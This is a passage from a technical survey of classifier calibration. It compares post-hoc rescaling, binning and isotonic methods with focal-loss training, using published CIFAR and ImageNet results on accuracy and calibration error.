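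The curve for each class never falls, so it never reverses the order of two images ranked by their score for that class. But cat and dog have different curves, so calibration can still change which of the two scores higher for a given image. The order-preserving calibrators of the previous section prevent this.

### Rescaling the logits

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so logit $z_k$ becomes $a_kz_k+b_k$. If cat has a logit of 2.0 and dog has 1.8, an offset of 0.3 for dog alone puts dog ahead. Like temperature scaling, vector scaling is fitted by minimising NLL on the held-out images, but it has 2K parameters instead of one.

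Matrix scaling also lets the classes affect each other. It multiplies the whole list of logits by a K-by-K matrix and adds an offset for each class:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$$

For example, a high logit for truck can now lower the result for aeroplane. The method has K² + K parameters, which is 110 for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares it to adding another fully connected layer to the network and warns that it may overfit to accidental features of the held-out images.

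Dirichlet calibration, which Meelis Kull and others introduced in 2019, applies the same kind of matrix and offsets to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. It adds a penalty on the offsets and on the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, which let classes affect each other.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to want this flexibility. When a linear classifier's inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution within each class, a single temperature is generally not enough to calibrate it exactly. Matrix scaling can do so if the spread is the same in every class. If the spreads differ, the exact correction also needs quadratic terms, with about K³ parameters.

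### Accuracy before and after on CIFAR

In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) applied all of these methods except Dirichlet calibration to trained networks from public repositories. They fitted each calibrator on 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000. The table averages their results over 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, with accuracy changes in percentage points. Vector and matrix scaling both include offsets.

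| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy change | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy change | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (93.36%) | 0.021 | (71.79%) | 0.134 |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Vector scaling | −0.07 | 0.017 | −0.27 | 0.039 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.16 | 0.017 | −0.51 | 0.058 |
| Histogram binning | −0.32 | 0.013 | −2.62 | 0.092 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.17 | 0.018 | −13.54 | 0.395 |

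On CIFAR-10 the accuracy losses are small, equivalent to about 4 to 16 of the 5,000 test images. Histogram binning has the lowest ECE and the largest accuracy loss, so there is a slight trade-off between calibration and accuracy on this dataset. There is no such trade-off on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling has the lowest average ECE and does not change accuracy, while matrix scaling makes both much worse.

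Randomness in training cannot explain these differences, because each comparison uses the same trained network before and after calibration. Isotonic regression lowered accuracy for 12 of the 13 CIFAR-10 networks and all 15 CIFAR-100 networks, and left it unchanged for the remaining one. These 28 results are weaker evidence than 28 independent ones would be, because the networks on each dataset presumably share the same calibration and test images, so an unrepresentative calibration set could affect them all.

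The effect of vector scaling on accuracy is less clear. It lowered accuracy for 13 of the 15 CIFAR-100 networks in the table. Vasilev and D'yakonov tested a second collection of 20 CIFAR-100 networks, trained with several different losses. Vector scaling raised accuracy for 16 of these, and the average change across all 20 was a gain of 0.18 points. For one of them, a 110-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy, it raised accuracy from 76.44% to 76.88%. On the same network, isotonic regression raised accuracy by 0.06 points, while histogram binning lowered it by 0.42 points and matrix scaling by 10.24.

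### Is overfitting the cause?

If overfitting causes these losses, they should grow as the number of held-out images per class shrinks. The second collection includes 50-layer ResNets trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each dataset had 5,000 held-out images for calibration.

| Data | Calibration images per class | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
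|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | −1.52 | −0.38 | +0.14 | −10.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25 | −5.06 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −17.32 |

The losses mostly follow this pattern, most steeply for matrix scaling, which has 40,200 parameters on Tiny ImageNet. But having more classes also makes the task harder in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

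Methods that fit more values tend to have larger average losses in the first table. On CIFAR-10, vector scaling fits 20 values, matrix scaling 110 and histogram binning up to 200, because Vasilev and D'yakonov used 20 bins per class. The average losses rise in the same order. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling fits 200 values, histogram binning up to 2,000 and matrix scaling 10,100, and matrix scaling has a larger average loss than histogram binning.

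Matrix scaling also produces the extreme confidence typical of an overfitted classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, it had an accuracy of 32.66% and an ECE of 0.658, which implies an average confidence of about 98% if it was overconfident in every bin.

The same failure appears in NLL. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues recalibrated a 110-layer ResNet on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.146, almost as much as temperature scaling (0.149). On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602, while matrix scaling raised it by 35.4. NLL can rise that much only if the recalibrated network gives the true class almost no probability on many images. Dirichlet calibration raised NLL by 0.400, so its penalty prevented most, but not all, of the increase.

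### The same matrix with a stronger penalty

The most direct test keeps all the parameters and changes only how the method fits them. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues propose in the same paper, first applies temperature scaling, so that the penalties act on logits of a similar size whatever the network's original confidence. It then fits the matrix

$$W=I+\mathrm{diag}(v)+M$$

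and the offsets $b$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts each class's own multiplier, and $M$, which is zero on the diagonal, contains the effects of the classes on each other. For $n$ held-out images, the fit minimises

$$\mathrm{NLL}+\frac{K^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\bigl(\lambda_v\lVert v\rVert+\lambda_b\lVert b\rVert\bigr)+\frac{(K(K-1))^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lambda_M\lVert M\rVert$$

The constants $\rho$, $\tau$ and the three $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. If $v$, $b$ and $M$ are all zero, only the temperature remains and no predicted class changes. More classes or fewer images strengthen the penalties, which pushes $v$, $b$ and $M$ closer to zero. With $\rho=\tau=1$ and 5,000 images, for example, the factor in front of $\lambda_M$ is 0.018 for ten classes and 1.98 for a hundred.

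On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, structured matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.608, slightly more than temperature scaling. On the much weaker LeNet, it lowered NLL by 0.273, about twice the 0.134 reduction from temperature scaling. Flexibility is therefore not harmful in itself, but it helps little when a network's errors are mostly plain overconfidence.

The same group measured accuracy in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dozens of post-hoc methods on nearly 2,000 pairs of dataset and model. Twenty of the pairs are image classifiers with between a few and 200 classes, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, birds and two kinds of medical image. The table gives average changes over these 20 pairs, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy. Negative changes in the last three columns are improvements.

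| Method | Accuracy change | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | +0.83 ± 0.48 | −0.052 | −0.58 | −0.089 |
| Vector scaling | +0.62 ± 0.47 | −0.048 | −0.49 | −0.085 |
| Isotonic regression | +0.16 ± 0.26 | −0.042 | +0.12 | −0.073 |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.041 | −0.54 | −0.086 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | −0.62 ± 0.73 | −0.003 | +0.82 | −0.051 |
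| Dirichlet calibration | −1.33 ± 1.67 | −0.001 | −0.21 | −0.031 |
| Matrix scaling | −4.39 ± 3.62 | +0.101 | +7.63 | +0.042 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −10.92 ± 8.73 | +0.051 | +0.17 | −0.067 |

Structured and plain matrix scaling have the same number of parameters and can represent the same corrections, but the structured version gains 0.83 points of accuracy while the plain version loses 4.39. This is strong evidence that overfitting causes most of plain matrix scaling's accuracy loss, and that a well-regularised calibrator can improve both accuracy and calibration.

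The gain of 0.83 points is an average over six datasets and may be smaller on CIFAR alone. Its interval treats the 20 experiments as independent, although many share a dataset. The researchers who developed structured matrix scaling also ran the benchmark, but vector scaling, an older method from Guo and colleagues, gained almost as much. On tabular data with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling gained only 0.16 ± 0.27 points in one set of experiments and 0.07 ± 0.10 in another, so its effect there could be zero.

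Dirichlet calibration might do better with tuning than it does in CalArena, which uses fixed settings for every method. Its inventors recommend choosing the penalty for each dataset by cross-validation on the held-out data.

### Isotonic regression against temperature scaling

On the 20 image classifiers, isotonic regression and temperature scaling improve the Brier score almost equally, by 0.042 and 0.041. But temperature scaling lowers NLL by 0.54, while isotonic regression raises it by 0.12.

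The likely reason is the bottom step of the isotonic curve. If none of the held-out images with the lowest probabilities for a class belong to it, the curve maps those probabilities to exactly zero. When a test image in that range does belong to the class, its NLL is infinite, or very large if the software replaces zero with a tiny number. The Brier score is bounded, so one such image has little effect on it. Researchers could therefore reasonably recommend isotonic regression on these data if they reported only the Brier score, but not if they reported only NLL.

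The flat steps also reduce accuracy. A variant called centred isotonic regression places each step's value at the centre of the step and draws straight lines between the centres, so different probabilities mostly stay different. In CalArena, it raised accuracy on the 20 image classifiers by 0.35 points, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary version. On eight ImageNet classifiers, it lowered accuracy by 0.51 points, compared with 1.01 for the ordinary version.

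### How equal-mass bins can destroy a classifier

The 10.92-point loss in the last row of the table has another cause besides overfitting. CalArena uses ten bins per class, and the equal-mass version puts a tenth of the held-out images in each bin. With 100 equally common classes, only 1% of the images belong to any one class. Even if all of a class's images fall into its top bin, they make up only a tenth of that bin, so no class can receive a value above 0.10 before the final division.

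On average, an image falls into the top bin of ten classes. Its true class and about nine others receive similar values near 0.10, so small random differences from sampling determine which class is predicted. With 1,000 classes, no class can receive a value above 0.01, and the average image is in the top bin of 100 classes. On the ImageNet classifiers, this version of histogram binning lowered accuracy by 73.73 points. It also improved ECE by 0.028, because confidence fell to about the same low level as accuracy.

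Scaling-binning, which Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma introduced in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), can fail in the same way. It first fits a smooth curve, such as a sigmoid, and then sorts the curve's outputs into bins. The curve reduces the noise that comes from having few images per bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated each class separately and judged the result by marginal calibration error, which compares each class's probabilities with that class's frequency and does not depend on which class has the highest probability.

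One of their tests used 100 bins for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Each of these equal-mass bins holds fewer examples than a class, so the ceiling disappears. The ceiling returns with about ten bins and a hundred classes, and choosing the predicted class from the binned values can then ruin accuracy even if each class's probabilities are well calibrated. This loss comes from using a per-class calibrator as a classifier, a use its inventors did not test. CalArena runs scaling-binning only on two-class tasks, where accuracy fell only slightly on average (−0.36 and −0.26 points on the two tabular collections).

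Users who want the binned probabilities can avoid any change in accuracy by keeping the network's original predicted class and taking only the confidence from the calibrator.

### A thousand classes

ImageNet is a harder test of flexible calibrators because matrix scaling needs just over a million parameters there. Vasilev and D'yakonov fitted it on 25,000 images for four networks, and accuracy fell by 14.7 points on average. CalArena leaves out all the matrix methods on ImageNet because fitting them would take too long.

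Vector scaling lowered accuracy by 0.11 ± 0.11 points on CalArena's eight ImageNet classifiers and did not improve the Brier score. A structured version, with the penalties described above but no effects between classes, changed accuracy by 0.00 ± 0.01 points. It improved the Brier score by 0.0033, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling. With so many classes, the penalties had reduced the structured version to little more than temperature scaling.

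## Focal loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Training-time methods aim to produce a network that needs no post-hoc correction, often by replacing cross-entropy with focal loss. Tsung-Yi Lin and others introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed using it to reduce overconfidence and reported no loss of accuracy "in almost all cases".

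### How the loss works

If the network gives an image's true class probability $p$, the focal loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The number $\gamma$ is fixed before training, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Training follows the slope of the loss rather than its value, so the slope matters more. Mukhoti and colleagues show that, for the network's last layer, the focal gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

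$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

| $p$ | Loss, $\gamma=0$ | Loss, $\gamma=3$ | Gradient factor, $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.413 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.679 | 1.29 |

An image whose correct class has probability 0.9 has almost no further influence on the weights, while one at 0.3 keeps most of its influence. With $\gamma=3$, the factor crosses 1 at about $p=0.25$. Focal loss therefore produces slightly larger gradients than cross-entropy at the start of training, when most probabilities are low, and much smaller ones later. In a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Large weights produce large logits, which lead to extreme confidence.

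Another explanation uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $H(\hat p)=-\sum_k\hat p_k\log\hat p_k$, which is highest when they are even. For $\gamma\ge1$, Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p)^\gamma\ge1-\gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\log p$ gives

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{focal}}\ge-\log p-\gamma(-p\log p)\ge\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}-\gamma H(\hat p)$$

The last step holds because $-p\log p$ is one of the terms that make up $H(\hat p)$. The right-hand side is cross-entropy minus a bonus for entropy. This is only a lower bound, so it suggests but does not prove that focal loss leads to more even probabilities. In the same ResNet experiment, entropy on misclassified test images was consistently but only slightly higher with focal loss.

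Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that, among images that look alike, 81% are cats and 19% are dogs. With $\gamma=3$, average focal loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog, which is badly underconfident. But cat still ranks first. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Nontawat Charoenphakdee and others that the probabilities minimizing focal loss rank the classes in the same order as the true probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, focal loss would therefore worsen calibration and leave accuracy unchanged. It helps in practice because the underconfidence it causes offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting the training images. The two may not cancel exactly, and focal loss should worsen calibration where a network is not already overconfident.

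The recommended version, FLSD-53, sets $\gamma$ to 5 for an image while its $p$ is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. This keeps the gradient factor above or close to 1 for images the network gets badly wrong. Most training images have $p$ above 0.2 for most of training, so FLSD-53 behaves much like a constant $\gamma=3$.

### The 2020 results in full

Mukhoti and colleagues trained four networks on each CIFAR dataset for 350 epochs, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. They compared focal loss with cross-entropy, Brier loss, MMCE and label smoothing. Brier loss uses the Brier score as the training loss. MMCE adds a penalty on calibration error to cross-entropy. Label smoothing, here with strength 0.05, moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. They also tested one network on Tiny ImageNet and two on text datasets: 20 Newsgroups (news articles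 sorted into 20 groups) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (film-review sentences labeled positive or negative).

The first table gives ECE over 15 bins before and after temperature scaling. Each temperature is the one that gave the lowest ECE on the validation images. Choosing it this way gave the baselines better results than fitting it by NLL.

| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | MMCE | Label smoothing | Focal, $\gamma=3$ | FLSD-53 |
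|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.175 → 0.034 | 0.065 → 0.036 | 0.153 → 0.024 | 0.078 → 0.040 | 0.051 → 0.020 | 0.045 → 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.191 → 0.044 | 0.079 → 0.047 | 0.191 → 0.039 | 0.110 → 0.059 | 0.086 → 0.040 | 0.086 → 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.153 → 0.029 | 0.043 → 0.027 | 0.132 → 0.044 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.030 → 0.016 |
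| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 0.210 → 0.043 | 0.052 → 0.023 | 0.191 → 0.031 | 0.129 → 0.075 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.037 → 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.044 → 0.014 | 0.018 → 0.011 | 0.046 → 0.012 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.015 → 0.014 | 0.016 → 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.044 → 0.011 | 0.026 → 0.013 | 0.051 → 0.014 | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.016 → 0.010 | 0.019 → 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.032 → 0.009 | 0.013 → 0.013 | 0.033 → 0.009 | 0.043 → 0.018 | 0.017 → 0.010 | 0.016 → 0.008 |
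| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.045 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.015 | 0.051 → 0.016 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.013 → 0.013 | 0.012 → 0.012 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.153 → 0.055 | 0.044 → 0.041 | 0.130 → 0.056 | 0.152 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.019 | 0.018 → 0.018 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional | 0.179 → 0.024 | 0.136 → 0.032 | 0.155 → 0.068 | 0.048 → 0.025 | 0.087 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.022 |
| SST | Tree-LSTM | 0.074 → 0.026 | 0.090 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.040 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.161 → 0.018 | 0.092 → 0.018 |

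The second gives the test error (the percentage of test examples the network gets wrong) with cross-entropy, and how many percentage points the error changes with each alternative. A minus sign means fewer errors.

| Data | Network | Cross-entropy error | Brier loss | MMCE | Label smoothing | Focal, $\gamma=3$ | FLSD-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 23.30% | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
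| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 22.73% | +2.37 | +0.34 | +0.70 | +0.19 | −0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 20.70% | −0.11 | +0.03 | +0.49 | −1.01 | −0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 24.52% | −0.77 | −0.52 | −0.47 | −1.27 | −1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.95% | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.34 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.89% | +0.59 | +0.51 | +0.63 | +0.19 | +0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.86% | +0.22 | +0.05 | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
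| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 5.00% | +0.11 | +0.41 | +0.09 | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 49.81% | +3.39 | +1.50 | −2.69 | −0.12 | −0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional | 26.68% | +0.38 | +0.55 | −0.65 | +2.58 | +1.30 |
| SST | Tree-LSTM | 12.85% | 0 | −0.99 | +0.38 | −0.66 | −0.05 |

"Almost all cases" is too strong a claim for CIFAR-10, where every alternative to cross-entropy has a higher error on every network. On CIFAR-100, FLSD-53 has a lower error than cross-entropy on all four networks.

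### Is the difference in accuracy real?

Each error figure seems to come from a single trained network, since Mukhoti and colleagues report no averages over runs. Their confidence intervals for ECE come from resampling the test images, so they don't reflect the randomness of training. On CIFAR-10, two runs of an identical recipe typically differ by about 0.2 points. FLSD-53's accuracy losses of 0.03 and 0.15 points are within that range, but its losses of 0.46 and 0.53 points are more than twice as large and harder to attribute to chance. On CIFAR-100, its gains of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.59 points are no larger than about one standard error of the difference between two networks tested on separate test sets. The 1.85-point gain for DenseNet is about three standard errors.

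In *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues retrained the same four architectures with three random seeds each. The table shows how much accuracy changed in each of the two studies when FLSD-53 replaced cross-entropy.

| Data | Network | Mukhoti and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | +0.08 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | +0.22 | +0.33 |
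| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | +0.59 | +0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | +1.85 | +0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | −0.53 | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | −0.46 | −0.03 |

All eight results have the same sign. If focal loss had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. They are not independent, because both studies use the same test images, but the agreement is still hard to dismiss as chance.

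The new runs changed the size of the accuracy differences more than their direction. The large DenseNet gain was mostly due to an unlucky baseline. Its cross-entropy error fell from 24.52% to 23.24% in the new runs, while its focal-loss error barely moved (22.67% and 22.71%). The average accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.29 to 0.11 points, and the average gain on CIFAR-100 shrank from 0.69 to 0.57 points with three seeds. The best estimate is therefore that focal loss lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10, possibly not at all, and raises it by about half a point on CIFAR-100.

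The strength of the loss matters too. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained the networks with $\gamma$ fixed at 1 and 2. These are averages over the four architectures:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.68 | 0.041 → 0.012 | 22.81 | 0.182 → 0.038 |
| Focal, $\gamma=1$ | 4.77 | 0.033 → 0.013 | 22.15 | 0.128 → 0.030 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 4.79 | 0.021 → 0.010 | 22.22 | 0.082 → 0.028 |
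| Focal, $\gamma=3$ | 4.95 | 0.015 → 0.012 | 22.15 | 0.050 → 0.023 |
| FLSD-53 | 4.97 | 0.016 → 0.010 | 22.13 | 0.050 → 0.023 |

On CIFAR-10, error rises slightly as $\gamma$ increases, which suggests a small trade-off. On CIFAR-100, $\gamma=1$ already achieves the full gain in accuracy, and higher values improve calibration without reducing accuracy. However, two schedules that used $\gamma=5$ on every image for the first 100 epochs and lower values later raised average CIFAR-10 error to about 5.35%, and one of them had an ECE close to that of cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues also warn that when $\gamma$ is 7 or more, the gradients nearly vanish by $p=0.5$, so training stalls while predictions are still ambiguous.

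### What is left after temperature scaling

Before temperature scaling, FLSD-53 cuts average ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.182 to 0.050. But anyone with held-out images can apply temperature scaling in seconds, so it is fairer to compare the scaled networks. After scaling, FLSD-53 reduces average ECE from 0.038 to 0.023 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.012 to 0.010 on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues found similar reductions, from 0.036 to 0.026 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.013 to 0.011 on CIFAR-10. In the 2020 study, cross-entropy with temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than unscaled FLSD-53 on six of the eight CIFAR networks. Retraining with focal loss is therefore hard to justify for someone who only wants a low ECE.

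However, ECE understates the benefit. After temperature scaling, average NLL on CIFAR-100 was 1.07 for cross-entropy and 0.85 for FLSD-53, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.198 and 0.171. Part of the gap may come from choosing temperatures by ECE instead of NLL, but the remaining calibration errors look too small to explain most of it. More likely, focal loss improves the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one. Consistent with this, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five most probable) rose by 0.67 to 3.16 points on all four CIFAR-100 networks.

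Focal loss also has a practical benefit at high confidence. After scaling, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy assigned confidence above 0.99 to 11.5% of test images, and 97.4% of those predictions were correct. With focal loss, 31.1% of images were above 0.99, and 99.7% of those predictions were correct. A user who accepts only such predictions could accept nearly three times as many, with fewer errors.

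### Brier loss and the text tasks

Brier loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, even though the Brier score, unlike focal loss, is strictly proper and so in principle should not. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, its error was 25.10%, against 22.73% for cross-entropy, a gap of nearly four standard errors. On Tiny ImageNet, it lost 3.39 points. Lin and colleagues reported larger drops, with accuracy falling by an average of 3.00 points on CIFAR-100 and from 49.88% to 27.66% on Tiny ImageNet.

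The trouble is probably in the optimisation. A proper loss guarantees a good optimum, but training may not reach it. When all $K$ classes have equal probability, as they roughly do at the start of training, the slope of the Brier score with respect to the true class's logit is $2/K$ times that of cross-entropy. With 200 classes the ratio is 1/100, so a learning rate suited to cross-entropy may be far too low for the Brier score.

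The text results are less favourable to focal loss. On the 3,999 test articles of 20 Newsgroups, FLSD-53 raised error by 1.30 points and constant $\gamma=3$ by 2.58, where the standard error for separate test sets is about 1 point. *AdaFocal* (Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley, 2022) reports a similar rise of 1.52 points on the same task with BERT, a pretrained language model. On SST, FLSD-53 and cross-entropy differed in accuracy by one sentence out of 1,821, but calibration got worse. ECE rose from 0.074 with cross-entropy to 0.092 with FLSD-53 and 0.161 with constant $\gamma=3$. The best temperatures for the two focal losses were 0.7 and 0.5, which shows that focal loss had lowered confidence too far.

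### Later tests where focal loss did badly

The same overshoot appears on ImageNet. Ghosh and colleagues trained three networks with cross-entropy, and their ECE, measured with equal-mass bins, was already low, between 0.013 and 0.029. Training with FLSD-53 instead gave an ECE between 0.168 and 0.192 and raised error by 1.28 to 1.45 points on 25,000 test images, more than three standard errors in each case. Even after temperature scaling, the focal-loss networks were worse calibrated than the cross-entropy ones.

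On Tiny ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested the network from the end of training, and FLSD-53 was 0.75 points more accurate than cross-entropy. Ghosh and colleagues built on the same code but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error. ResNet-50's error fell to 42.90% with cross-entropy and 45.12% with FLSD-53, which put focal loss 2.22 points behind. The gap was similar for ResNet-110, at 2.35 points. So at least on this dataset, focal loss seems to have gained accuracy mainly by limiting the damage from training too long, and choosing a good checkpoint removed the advantage. It is unclear whether this also explains the half-point gain on CIFAR-100.

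The worst results for focal loss come from Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*. They froze two large pretrained image networks, BiT and CoAtNet, and trained only a small classifier on the networks' features. The table gives averages over 30 runs. "Coarse" means CIFAR-100's classes are merged into 20 groups.

| Data | Frozen network | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, focal | ECE, untreated | ECE, focal | ECE, isotonic regression |
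|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BiT | 91.25% | 90.61% | 0.066 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | CoAtNet | 93.14% | 92.37% | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse | BiT | 78.81% | 75.65% | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse | CoAtNet | 80.22% | 72.67% | 0.232 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | BiT | 68.11% | 53.36% | 0.160 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 | CoAtNet | 71.57% | 65.10% | 0.138 | 0.149 | 0.028 |

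On the full CIFAR-100 with CoAtNet, focal loss worsened both accuracy and calibration. Isotonic regression, by contrast, lowered ECE in every row and changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points.

With 30 runs, chance cannot explain these accuracy drops, but the loss function may not be the only cause. Gharoun and colleagues ran a separate search over classifier designs and settings for focal loss, so the two accuracy columns differ in more than the loss function. A drop of almost 15 points on identical features is many times larger than any CIFAR accuracy drop in the studies that trained whole networks, which suggests that some of the focal-loss classifiers were poorly trained. Gharoun and colleagues conclude that the effect of focal loss depends heavily on the architecture. At the least, gains measured on ResNets trained from scratch do not automatically carry over to a small classifier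 on frozen features.

### Successors to focal loss

Several newer losses are designed to keep focal loss from making networks underconfident. AdaFocal, Ghosh and colleagues' method, groups the validation images by confidence after every epoch. It raises $\gamma$ for groups where the network is overconfident and lowers it where the network is underconfident. If $\gamma$ falls far enough, AdaFocal switches to a loss that gives *more* weight to confident examples. On ImageNet this restored accuracy to the cross-entropy level, with an ECE between 0.012 and 0.019. But on CIFAR-10, error was 0.20 to 0.64 points higher than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it was lower for three networks and 0.06 points higher for the fourth. The CIFAR baselines are the 2020 figures, including the unlucky DenseNet run.

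Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*, add the strongest competitor below the true class, with probability $p_j$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{dual}}=-(1-p+p_j)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Suppose the true class has probability 0.5. Ordinary focal loss is the same whether one other class has 0.49 or 99 other classes share the remaining 0.5 equally. With $\gamma=5$, dual focal loss weights the first case by 0.95 and the second by 0.03, so training continues to separate the two close classes.

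Tao and colleagues report an unscaled ECE between 0.011 and 0.029 on CIFAR-100, with lower error than cross-entropy on all four networks. They describe this as no trade-off. On CIFAR-10, however, error was 0.10 to 0.43 points higher than with cross-entropy on all four. They used one seed and compared their results with the same 2020 baselines, so these comparisons do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

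Lin and colleagues, who include all three inventors of dual focal loss, retested that loss with three seeds. They also introduced BSCE-GRA, which multiplies the cross-entropy gradient directly by a version of the Brier score. Their reason is that focal loss's gradient factor peaks at moderately low $p$, so the images the network gets most wrong do not receive the largest weight. The table shows their results averaged over the four architectures.

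| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy change | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy change | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (95.23%) | 0.043 → 0.013 | (77.73%) | 0.177 → 0.036 |
| FLSD-53 | −0.11 | 0.016 → 0.011 | +0.57 | 0.046 → 0.026 |
| Dual focal loss | −0.27 | 0.016 → 0.010 | +0.10 | 0.040 → 0.026 |
| BSCE-GRA | −0.22 | 0.010 → 0.009 | +0.08 | 0.021 → 0.020 |

Dual focal loss's unscaled ECE on CIFAR-100 was about twice the 0.019 average reported in the original paper, and most of its accuracy gain disappeared. BSCE-GRA has the lowest ECE, but it lacks FLSD-53's half-point accuracy gain on CIFAR-100. After temperature scaling, the two methods' ECEs differ by only 0.006.

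## Adding a calibration penalty to the training loss

Focal loss reduces overconfidence indirectly, by giving less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. Other methods add a separate penalty for miscalibration to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{primary}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The primary loss is usually cross-entropy or focal loss. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is fixed before training, and at $\beta=0$ the network trains on the primary loss alone.

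### Why ECE cannot be the penalty

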